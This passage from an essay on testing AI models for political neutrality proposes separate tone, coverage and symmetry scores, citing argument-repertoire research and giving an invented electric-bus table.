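Readers of the calm two-sided bus answer should be able to mention the price, the winters and the electrical upgrades, while readers of a one-sided version might guess the price and miss the rest. If readers of the calm and heated one-sided answers name equally few drawbacks, but the calm group rates its answer as more balanced, then the calm tone has improved their opinion of the answer but not their knowledge. Heated wording might even help readers if it makes them suspicious enough to think of objections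 themselves.

Political scientists have used a similar measure for more than two decades. In *Argument Repertoire as a Reliable and Valid Measure of Opinion Quality*, Cappella, Price and Nir asked people for reasons for their own opinion and reasons others might have for the opposite one. A person's *argument repertoire* is the number of relevant reasons they can give. The measure proved reliable, and people with higher scores were more likely to attend online discussions during the 2000 US presidential campaign. *Does Disagreement Contribute to More Deliberative Opinion?* applied it in a survey of 1,684 Americans and found that people who encountered more disagreement could give more reasons for views they didn't share, though a survey can't show which came first.

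More recent experiments have used such measures to study what people take from AI tools:

- Pitre and Luther (2024), in *ArguMentor*, tested a tool that highlights claims in opinion articles and supplies counter-arguments. Readers could produce more arguments and counter-arguments after using it. That is encouraging, though the tool had just shown them some.
- *Search or Chat?* (2026) comes closest to the test described here. Participants list arguments for and against a proposal, such as banning bottled water, then use a chatbot or a search engine and list them again. The researchers predicted that the chatbot would add fewer new arguments.
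- *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) counted valid arguments in essays about whether a city should accept a $19 million offer. Among people with enough time, those who could use a language model only late in the task favoured their own side less than those who had none, with about as many arguments. People with access from the start saw more valid arguments but seemed to think less about the question afterwards.
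- *Generative Echo Chamber?* (2024) used a looser version, in which people wrote 50 to 100 words about a controversial topic after a web search or a conversation with an AI.

These experiments varied the tool or the time available. None varied tone and one-sidedness independently, but researchers could add the same question to an experiment that did, with little extra work.

Counting reasons gives five weak arguments a higher score than one decisive one, so graders should also record whether a reader mentioned the most important considerations on the list. *Argument repertoire*, a short guide to the measure, notes that scores are higher among people who are older, better educated and more interested in politics, and that they may partly reflect a liking for debate. Randomly assigning people to answers spreads these differences evenly across groups.

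Testing people before and after reading, as in *Search or Chat?*, shows how much each person learned. But someone who has just tried to list the drawbacks of electric buses will probably look for them in the answer. To find out what ordinary readers miss, researchers can instead test people only after they read and compare their results with those of a separate group that reads nothing.

### A protocol with separate scores

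A neutrality test for assistants could use these methods together but report their results separately. Testers would choose disputed questions, have a supporter and an opponent of each position ask them, and give the answers three scores.

*Tone* measures how heated the wording is. In *NeuS*, a 2022 study of news summaries, Lee and colleagues calculated it by looking up clearly positive or negative words in a dictionary of emotional ratings and adding up their intensity. They skipped any word that also appeared in a neutral summary of the same event, since an article about a riot has to use the word "riot". A dictionary can't recognise sarcasm, so people should also rate a sample of the answers. Expressed certainty needs a separate count, because a calm answer can still be overconfident.

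*Coverage* has a separate score for each side of the reference list, which makes one-sidedness visible. Counting unsupported claims as well stops a model from gaining by padding its answer. Coverage depends on whether the answer includes the listed considerations, whereas the OvertonScore depends on whether people feel represented.

*Symmetry* compares what the two users received. A simple version is the share of listed considerations that appear in only one of the two answers, so 0 percent means both answers covered the same considerations. When users ask for a persuasive essay, testers would instead compare how willing and thorough the assistant was for each user.

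The following table applies the protocol to four imaginary assistants that answer a supporter and an opponent of electric buses. The tone scores are invented and run from 1 (calm) to 7 (heated):

| What the assistant does | Tone | Benefits covered | Drawbacks covered | In only one answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calmly gives both users all six considerations | 1.5 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Calmly gives both users the benefits and the price | 1.5 | 100% | 33% | 0% |
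| Calmly gives each user only their own side | 1.5 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Heatedly gives both users all six considerations | 6.0 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The coverage figures are averages over the two answers. The second assistant would pass a test of tone and symmetry, and only its coverage of drawbacks shows that its answers are one-sided. The third covers both sides equally on average, and only its symmetry score shows that it tells users what they want to hear. The fourth is as informative as the first, but a single neutrality score might hide this.

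Style can sway both people and model judges, so graders should record whether each consideration is present before anyone rates the whole answer. Testers should also check how closely a model judge agrees with human graders on calm and heated versions of the same content. A crossed experiment and a reader test on a sample of the answers would then show whether differences in coverage matter to readers.

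### Who writes the reference list

A measure of coverage is limited by the list of facts it uses. PoliFrameQA took its list from three short news texts, so it can't detect when an answer omits a fact that all three left out. GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers the list was based on, and Lai and colleagues sensibly excluded the model from their rankings because it would have had an advantage. The 2021 summarisation study used a centrist outlet's article as its standard, so anything that outlet omitted was also missing from the standard.

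To make a better list, supporters and opponents of a position would each nominate the strongest considerations for their own side. A specialist with no stake in the decision would then remove false claims, note how strong the evidence is for the others, and add what both sides had missed. For electric buses, the specialist could be a transit engineer who knows how long electrical upgrades take. On the death penalty, a criminologist could correct a claim about deterrence but would have no authority to remove the view that murderers deserve to die.

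An independent editor would then merge duplicates and stop either side from lengthening its case by splitting one argument into five. The company whose model is being tested should not choose any of these people. The group should finish the list before anyone sees the answers, and publish it with a date, because prices and evidence change.

The participants won't always agree on what to list. An opponent of electric buses might want to include the risk of battery fires, while a supporter might consider that risk too small to mention. The editor can mark such entries as disputed, and testers can report coverage with and without them. If an assistant looks one-sided only when battery fires are on the list, readers can decide whether that entry belongs.
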